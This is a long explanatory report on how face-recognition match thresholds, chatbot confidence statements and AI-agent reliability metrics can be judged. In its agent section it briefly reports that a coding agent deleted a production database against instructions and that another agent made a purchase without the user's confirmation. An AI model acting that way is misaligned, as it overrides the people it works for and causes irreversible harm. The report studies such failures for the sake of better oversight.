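Police forces that use face recognition can choose the match threshold, which is how alike two images must be before the software reports a match. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a UK measurement institute, has tested the systems that British forces use and measured how their errors change with the threshold. Two forces that scan crowds with cameras chose a strict threshold. For the national database of custody photographs, police chiefs adopted a stricter threshold but abandoned it within about a month.

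### From scores to matches

Face recognition software turns each face image into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. Two pictures of the same person usually score higher than pictures of two different people, but the ranges overlap. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, found a pair of different people with a score of 0.653. In 13 of about 4,000 searches, two pictures of the same person scored lower than that, typically because of glasses or shadows. Therefore, no threshold could have accepted every true pair and rejected every false one. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

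Police use these scores in two ways. In live recognition, software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watch list and alerts officers to possible matches. In retrospective recognition, an officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV, and receives a ranked list of candidates from stored custody photographs. In both, the true match rate is how often the system correctly matches a person whose photograph it holds, and the false match rate is how often it matches anyone else to one of those photographs.

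The software compares each face with every image on the list, so false alerts grow with both numbers:

expected false alerts ≈ faces scanned × images on the list × chance of a false match in one comparison

The approximation works while false matches are rare. In Mansfield's test, at a threshold of 0.60, the chance was about one in 59 million per comparison. That would produce these false alerts:

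| Faces scanned | List of 1,000 | List of 10,000 | List of 178,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 21 |
| 35,000 | 0.6 | 5.9 | 105 |

As with the sepsis alert, the share of alerts that are correct also depends on the base rate, here the number of wanted people in the crowd.

### The 2023 test of live recognition

In July and August 2022, researchers mixed about 400 people, mostly hired extras and some police cadets, into the crowds at five live deployments in London and Cardiff. The participants walked past the cameras about 4,000 times in total. The researchers later replayed the video through NEC's NeoFace V4, the software used by the Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police. The watch list held 178,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. To measure the true match rate, the researchers added the participants' photographs to the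 list.

| Threshold | True match rate | False alerts per 35,000 people, list of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | None seen in the test |
| 0.62 | 82% | 1 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 5 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 9 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 23 |

Mansfield's headline figure for the 0.60 threshold was higher, 89%, because he had also relaxed the settings that determine which faces are clear enough to compare. Relaxing them produced slightly more false matches.

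At a threshold of 0.56, 33 participants had a false match, and 22 of them were Black, although Black participants made 29% of the walks. At 0.60, with the relaxed settings, seven participants had a false match: four Asian, three Black and none White. Mansfield reported that this imbalance was not statistically significant. White participants made 45% of the walks, so if ethnicity makes no difference, the chance that all seven would come from other groups is about 1.5% (0.55⁷). That figure overstates the evidence because the comparison was chosen after seeing the result, but seven cases are too few to show that the system treats the groups alike.

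At a threshold of 0.60, the true match rate was 91% for Asian, 89% for White and 86% for Black participants. For Black women it was 83%, and the difference from everyone else just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). Under one of Mansfield's criteria, a system is equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant. A system can meet that criterion despite real differences if the test has few participants or few errors.

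The absence of false matches at 0.64 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 4,000 trials were not independent. They were repeated walks by about 400 people, and some faces are much more prone to false matches than others. If the trials had been independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the false match rate below 0.004% for a list of 10,000. If each person counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 0.04%, or 15 false alerts in a crowd of 35,000.

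Real deployments provide better evidence. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports that 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were true, with a false match rate of 0.0003%. POST gives the threshold as 0.6. But according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, the Met has used 0.64 since July 2024, so these results provide little evidence about accuracy at 0.6. They also don't count the people on the watch list whom the system missed, about one in five at 0.64 in Mansfield's test.

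Mansfield recommended 0.6 or above, and both forces now use 0.64. South Wales Police allows a lower setting only with a full written rationale. Mansfield's recommendation was a usable reliability statement because it specified the software version, the list size and a setting the forces could adopt.

Essex Police followed the same advice with different software. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the force promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" in its impact assessment. That figure came from the NEC test, but Essex used a Corsight system, and scores from different algorithms are not comparable. Essex ran its system at 55, on another scale. NPL later measured a true match rate of 89% at that setting, but a University of Cambridge experiment with paid actors found 50.7%. Essex paused its deployments after identifying possible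 problems with accuracy and bias.

### The test of the national database

The Police National Database uses software from a third supplier, Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reused photographs of 401 participants from the earlier project, including phone pictures and selfies, and about 180,000 custody images. The study ran 3,513 searches for people with a photograph in the database and 3,914 searches for people whose photograph was left out.

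Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But such a search returns only wrong candidates when the right person is absent. At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false matches and the true match rate was 91.9%. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raised the true match rate to 99.8% and the false match rate to 32.6%.

| Person in the submitted image | True match rate at 0.90 | False match rate at 0.85 | At 0.80 | At 0.75 | At 0.70 |
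|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Among Black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

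At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for White women, though this ratio is imprecise because White women's 0.1% rate represents roughly one false match in 800 searches. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduced the ratio to five but widened the gap from about 10 percentage points to 57, so the difference affected many more people.

A false match mainly affects the person whose custody photograph the software returns, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the submitted image. NPL estimated which groups would be wrongly returned as the top candidate at a threshold of 0.70 if submitted images followed the mix of arrests in England and Wales. Black women would make up 9% of these false top candidates, compared with about 1% of arrests, and white men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests.

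The real false match rates may be higher, because the national database holds about 19 million images, roughly a hundred times as many as the test database. By the multiplication rule, a false match rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 20% in a search of the whole national database. This estimate is rough, because the rule breaks down at high rates and NPL's database contained equal numbers from each group, while the national one may not.

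### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

NPL had results well before the published report. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%.

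The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, later examined the same events. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports from the inspection that the NPCC told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month. The two accounts give different dates, but both describe the reversal and give the same operational reason for it.

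The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, found out more than a year later. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, the deputy commissioner said that the office had learned of the bias only the previous week, and called this disappointing given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

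The Home Office, the government department that provides the database jointly with the NPCC, had published the test a day earlier. Its *Summary* (2025) said that, at the setting police used, the software found the person in over 99% of searches for someone in the database. It described the bias as a greater chance of wrongly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but gave neither the threshold nor any group's false match rate at that threshold. Wilding and Boffey asked for the current threshold, but the Home Office and NPCC refused to disclose it.

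The 99% figure narrows the range of possible thresholds, because the true match rate in NPL's test reached 99% only at 0.80 or below. If the police used a threshold between 0.70 and 0.80, the false match rate on NPL's images was between 10% and 72% for Black women and between zero and 8% for White men, which an overseer could not have learned from the summary alone.

A similar omission had occurred after the 2023 test. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reported that retrospective searches with NEC's software showed no variation between groups. That was true of searches for people in the database, but in searches for people who were not in it, 17 participants had a score of at least 0.56 with someone else, and 11 of those participants were Black.

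By the time the Home Office published its summary, it had asked HMICFRS to carry out the inspection, and police had reissued training and guidance and updated their equality assessments. The Home Office had also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and says police can run it at settings with no significant variation between groups. It planned operational tests for early 2026. In November 2026 the government said police would be able to deploy the new algorithm the next year, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The government also promised a law, mandatory evidence from independent bias tests, and a regulator with the power to pause deployments.

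The ICO has audited five police forces. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations, of which the forces accepted 93 fully and 14 in part. Greater Manchester Police had no policy for using the national database.

### How well officers catch wrong matches

The main safeguard at the lower threshold is human review. A trained operator examines the candidates and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting. The Home Office says this reduces the risk of investigating the wrong person. But NPL left human review out of both tests, so its figures do not measure how many false matches officers catch.

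The task is harder than comparing two random faces. The software has already searched a huge collection for the faces most like the one submitted, so the wrong candidates are likely to look like the suspect.

The available evidence is about what officers know and the procedures they follow. A match does not meet the legal requirement for identification evidence, but about a third of the 779 database users in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users responded, so they may not represent the rest.

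According to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action. We can't calculate an error rate from these without the total number of cases.

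Audits could have supplied one, but according to NPCC figures that LBC cites, only two forces had audited the correct number of searches, and 22 sent incomplete returns or none. Seven had not appointed an auditor.

Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, according to the NPCC documents. HMICFRS could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Because the records are so poor, the lack of reports is weak evidence that reviewers catch the errors. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, cites one man whom police wrongly arrested and held for nine hours, and another who was taken to court.

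### Whether the lower threshold is worth its errors

Police argue that a match is only a lead. A reviewer may need only a few minutes to reject a wrong candidate, while a missed match may leave a serious offender unidentified. Forces complained that with the higher threshold "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". NPL's findings give this argument some support, since the researchers note that police may need to adjust the threshold for images of different quality. CCTV images are often worse than the mostly clear test photographs, so a high threshold could reject more true matches among them.

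The reasoning differs for live recognition, where a false alert can lead officers to stop someone within moments. An anti-knife-crime campaigner who is suing the Met says officers detained him for 30 minutes after a false match. The Met's higher threshold for live recognition reduces the number of such stops, but it also means the system misses more wanted people.

Critics reply that database errors also harm innocent people. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that incorrect matches also waste police resources. Big Brother Watch objects that police still use settings they know to be biased, and that without records, people could become suspects with no documented reason. HMICFRS also found custody photographs in the database that police should have deleted.

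The fall from 56% to 14% counts true and false matches together, so it does not show that police lost useful leads. Even at 0.90, the strictest setting in NPL's test, the software kept 92% of true matches. If it kept the same share on police images, at most about 15% of searches could have returned the right person at the lower threshold (14 ÷ 0.92), and at least 41% would have returned only wrong people. The software would probably lose more true matches on CCTV images, so the real split is unknown. But true matches may be rare. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* found that about 2% of 4,006 retrospective searches by Police Scotland, some of them in a separate child-abuse image database, produced a positive match.

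Under that assumption, 1,000 searches at the lower threshold would return the right person about a dozen more times than at the higher one, along with roughly 410 results containing only wrong people. If operators wrongly accepted a face in 5% of those results, they would pass on about 20 wrong people for a dozen extra true matches, or four wrong people if the rate were 1%. The investigating officer might catch some of these, but nobody has published how many.

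The NPCC could measure both unknowns. It could rerun searches from solved cases at each threshold and count the true matches that the stricter setting loses. It could also mix results known to contain only wrong faces into operators' ordinary work and record how often they accept a wrong face, separately for each ethnic group and sex.

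## Chatbots that state how sure they are

A chatbot can attach a statement of confidence to each answer and let the user decide whether to accept or check it, whereas officers running a police search see the candidates that pass a threshold someone else has set. These statements are useful only if the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and people respond to it sensibly.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

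A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. This takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to probabilities that chatbot users don't normally see. It also works poorly for free text, because a model may spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so that each has a low probability although all three mean the same thing. A developer can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of "true", but this takes a second query.

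Later training can also distort the probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities closely matched its success rate after pretraining, when it had only learned to imitate text, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers.

A user can also ask the chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words to the output. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it can shift for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models are overconfident when playing the role of an expert, and that their confidence varies with the race, gender and age of the role. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in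 *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, cite earlier work in which stated percentages were less accurate than confidence read from token probabilities.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, in its simplest form, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they scatter:

entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

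Here *p*₁ is the share of answers in the first group, and so on. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is 0.33, and if they split evenly into five groups, it is 1.61. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for this method across 30 combinations of model and task. This means that in about a fifth of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer looked at least as trustworthy. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

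Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly reveals that it is guessing only if its answers vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, and the right answer is 1. If nine of those ten answers had been 2, this method would have assigned high confidence to a wrong answer.

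A chatbot can express doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure, but...". Words fit into a conversation and need no special access, but they give no error rate, and the doubt may be invented. In one of Steyvers and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the researchers told it to explain briefly why it was not sure, it gave a mistaken physical reason and ended by naming a different, wrong option.

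### Why training and grading reward guessing

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that hallucinations start in pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of such facts that appear exactly once is an approximate lower limit on the model's error rate for them. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

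One of those assumptions is a weak form of calibration, which pretraining tends to produce. Calibration at this stage therefore occurs alongside errors rather than preventing them. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know".

How often models should decline to answer depends partly on what developers reward. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions, doing simple sums and otherwise declining to answer. Such a system would be of little use for anything else.

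Most tests give developers a reason to prefer models that guess. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 400, while the second guesses and scores higher because it gets 100 of them right.

| Scoring rule | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer, no penalty | 600 | 700 |
| Each wrong answer loses 1 point | 600 | 400 |
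| Each wrong answer loses 9 points | 600 | −2,000 |

Without a penalty for false answers, the guessing model ranks higher despite giving 300 of them. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

They propose that tests state a confidence target *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to score

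*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* exceeds *t*. An overseer can derive the target from the cost of errors. In the earlier check-or-accept example, checking was worthwhile above an error probability of 12.5%. That overseer would want unchecked answers only above 87.5% confidence, which corresponds to a penalty of 7 points.

The scoring argument applies to a model trained purely to maximise test scores. Developers also train models on human preferences, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this pushes them the same way, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Kalai and colleagues did not test whether training with the new scoring rule would make a model decline the right questions.

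### The gap between a model's confidence and its users' confidence

Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in the same answers. They measured the model's confidence from its token probabilities. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, but not the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The 301 participants, recruited in the United States through Prolific, each judged answers to 40 questions. Some judged answers to MMLU exam questions from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model. Others judged short trivia answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

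Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are sorted into bands of similar confidence. An error of 0.26 means confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The discrimination figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
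| Calibration error, people reading default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, people reading matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, people reading default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination, people reading matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

People who read the models' normal explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do significantly better. On the exam questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

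The choice of questions explains some of this overconfidence. The researchers drew questions evenly from different levels of model confidence, which made hard questions unusually common. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment, but on 85% of the full set of 5,000. Someone who expected 85% would have been 22 points overconfident in the experiment but correct about the full set. The choice of questions doesn't explain the overconfidence about PaLM 2, which was right on 50% of the selected questions and 51% of the full set. People's calibration error was largest for PaLM 2.

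Discrimination also depends on the mix of questions. GPT-4o mini's discrimination was 0.85 on the larger trivia set and 0.78 on the selected questions. A developer who publishes such a figure therefore needs to specify the operational profile it was measured under, as with an error rate.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

A second experiment varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations but were no better at telling which answers were right, with discrimination scores of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. Long explanations may increase trust more than they inform when users cannot evaluate the reasoning themselves.

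The wording strongly affected people's confidence, so the researchers tested wording that matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they chose "not sure" for probabilities up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. As the table shows, matched wording improved both calibration and discrimination for all three models.

However, no participant used a chatbot that followed this rule. Each participant saw the different wordings regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers then kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the confidence. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method's results look better. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.65 and calibration error 0.20, a smaller improvement over the default explanations than the best cut-offs gave. On the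 other hand, participants could not learn that "not sure" meant anything, because it appeared as often with high-confidence answers as with low-confidence ones. Regular users of a chatbot with matched wording might learn to take "not sure" more seriously.

### What people do with expressed doubt

Matched wording did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Across both experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but could not choose a better one, as in the earlier onboarding experiment on exam questions.

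Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, found that a system's expressions of doubt can make its users more accurate. In their preregistered experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. First-person doubts, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced people's confidence in the system and made them less likely to agree with it. People also accepted fewer wrong answers, and their own answers were more accurate. The results of the two experiments are compatible if the people answering medical questions had a better alternative to the system's answer. The experiments also differ in subject, design and wording, so other explanations are possible.

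How a chatbot words its confidence matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share of people relying on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

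People relied on "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's". A chatbot that leaves out its doubts may therefore seem fairly sure. Almost nobody relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's", which could lead to under-reliance. If answers with that phrase were right 60% of the time and the user alone would be right 35% of the time, rejecting them all would lower the user's accuracy on those questions by 25 percentage points. The participants did a simulated trivia task without real model output, so their responses show how people read the phrases rather than how they would behave in a long conversation.

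A more recent experiment looked at behaviour during longer tasks. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false information in the answers of a chatbot based on GPT-4 and recorded how 77 people used it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The people who relied on it most tended to copy whole sections and return to its answers repeatedly. Some hesitated over a false answer and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but accepted the answer anyway.

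Even users who had doubts of their own did not always check independently, which qualifies the earlier results. When a chatbot expresses doubt, users might likewise just ask it again instead of checking elsewhere. However, the experiment probably encouraged reliance on the chatbot, because the time limits made its help necessary. The experiment also did not vary whether the chatbot expressed doubt.

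### Judging a model by a few answers

When a chatbot gives no useful statement of confidence, users have to judge it partly by the answers they have already seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how they do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task.

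For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the first answer did not change people's estimate of whether the model would get the second right. When it did, their reasoning was often sensible by human standards but wrong for the model. People who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, yet Llama-2-70B failed the arithmetic question after getting the economics one right. It also correctly tracked players who swapped positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question.

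A better model can produce worse results if it leads people to use it too widely. Suppose model 1 can do only arithmetic, while model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users quickly learn to give model 1 only arithmetic, so its answers are always right. They assume that model 2 can do all three and use it equally for each, so a third of its answers are wrong. Model 2 is at least as good as model 1 on every question, but its operational profile is harder because users also give it calculus.

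Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They trained a small language model on the survey responses to predict people's expectations, and compared those predictions with each model's actual answers. GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569, for users who would accept a 50% chance of success. It came last, with 0.379, for users who required 99%. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

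The evidence for that conclusion is weak. At 99%, the other models scored between 0.381 and 0.392, and at 95% GPT-4 was in the middle of the group. Each score came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the strictest threshold, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, and a strong model gives few of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The individual failures are better evidence that people misjudge models, though they come from a model released in 2023.

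### What calibration would leave unsolved

Stating a confidence level with each answer could replace some of this guesswork, but some problems would remain even with perfect calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 600 labelled "95%" and 400 labelled "60%". The first group contains 30 errors and the second contains 160. As in the earlier example, a check costs 1 and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs 10.

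| What the user checks | Uncaught errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 190 | 1,900 |
| Everything | 38 | 1,380 |
| All answers labelled "60%" | 62 | 1,020 |
| Half the answers labelled "60%" | 126 | 1,460 |

The labels help users who act on them, but a user who checks only half of the doubtful answers does worse than one who ignores the labels and checks everything. A user who checks only doubtful answers will also miss the 30 errors labeled "95%".

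Confident errors matter most when mistakes are expensive. If an uncaught error cost 100 instead of 10, checking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeded 1.25%. The user would then have to check even the "95%" answers, so the labels would save no work. To save the user work, the chatbot would need to identify a group of answers that are right more than 98.75% of the time, with enough testing to support that claim.

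A developer could instead have the chatbot decline to answer when its confidence is low, but it would then withhold many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model has to discard more than half of its correct answers, and it would answer fewer than 400 out of 1,000 questions. The paper adds that most frontier models seldom decline, so they give more answers but also hallucinate more. Better discrimination would improve this trade-off in a way that better calibration alone would not.

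It is also unclear how well calibration carries over to unfamiliar questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident on exam questions, while GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident on trivia, so a user cannot apply one standard correction. None of these experiments deliberately tested questions unlike the training data, and all used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) still describes current language models as unable to produce reliable estimates of their own uncertainty.

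An organisation can test a chatbot's stated confidence on its own questions by checking a random sample of answers at each confidence level. If 90 of 100 independent answers labelled "90%" are correct, the true rate is probably between about 84% and 96%. That may be precise enough to decide which answers staff should check, but not to let a chatbot give medical or legal advice unchecked.

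## Reliability profiles for AI agents

A user can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an AI agent acts through software tools and may send a payment or delete a file before anyone has checked. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites two such cases. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

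A success rate is a poor guide to supervising an AI agent. Suppose two customer-service agents each complete 90% of their tasks. One fails only on group bookings, where it stops and reports an error. The other fails on bookings of every kind and sometimes refunds the wrong amount. A manager can send group bookings to staff and leave the rest to the first agent, but someone has to watch everything the second one does.

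### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues drew four dimensions of reliability from how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it performs as well when the wording, tools or data formats change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates if it has succeeded. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are. The researchers measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

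| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence into another's, as a share of the longer sequence |
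| Consistency | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
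| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a successful task has higher confidence than a failed one |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that have one |

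The two metrics for actions can differ sharply. Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and reads, searches, edits and tests in the next. The mix of actions is identical, so the score for mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes across four steps, so the score for order is 0.5. An auditor who expects the same procedure every time would care about the score for order.

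Consistency is the average of the outcome, action and resource scores, with the two action scores averaged first. Robustness is the average of its three metrics. For predictability the researchers use only the Brier score, because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. The overall reliability score is then

reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) ÷ 3

The researchers intended the metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier score partly depends on it. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence scores 0.79, while one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.91. Neither agent's stated confidence indicates which tasks it will get wrong, so part of any improvement in predictability may reflect higher accuracy.

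### Two agents with the same accuracy

The formula for outcome consistency comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest, at 0.25, when an agent succeeds on half of its attempts. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 0.25 = (2*p* − 1)²

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks five times each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
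|---|---|---|
| Results | 60 tasks succeed every time, 40 never do | Every task succeeds three times in five |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 60% | 100% |
| Tasks solved all five times | 60% | 0% |

An overseer who finds out which 40 tasks agent A fails can give those to someone else and trust the agent with the rest. Agent B solves none of the tasks reliably, but it can solve any of them with enough attempts. It is therefore useful for writing code that a program can test automatically, because wrong attempts do no harm and the test identifies the right one. It is much less useful for issuing refunds, because a wrong first attempt already moves money.

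An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1 on consistency, so a high score does not show that an agent is capable. Measuring over five runs also makes erratic agents look somewhat steadier than they are. If an agent's success on every task were a coin flip, its true score would be 0, but some tasks would succeed or fail five times in a row by luck, and its measured score would average 0.2.

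### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score from the two safety metrics:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The researchers assign each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and causes severe harm (severity 1) in one task out of 100, which gives it a safety score of 0.99. Averaging all four dimensions would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85, and eliminating the severe harm would add only 0.0025 more. Yet if the agent handled 200 tasks a day, it would cause severe harm about twice a day. The researchers therefore report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint, so a high score elsewhere cannot offset any deterioration in safety.

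The separate safety score is still an average, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. The score counts the worst violation only four times as much as the mildest, although losing a database can do thousands of times as much damage as misnaming a file. An overseer needs the number of severe violations and a description of each one.

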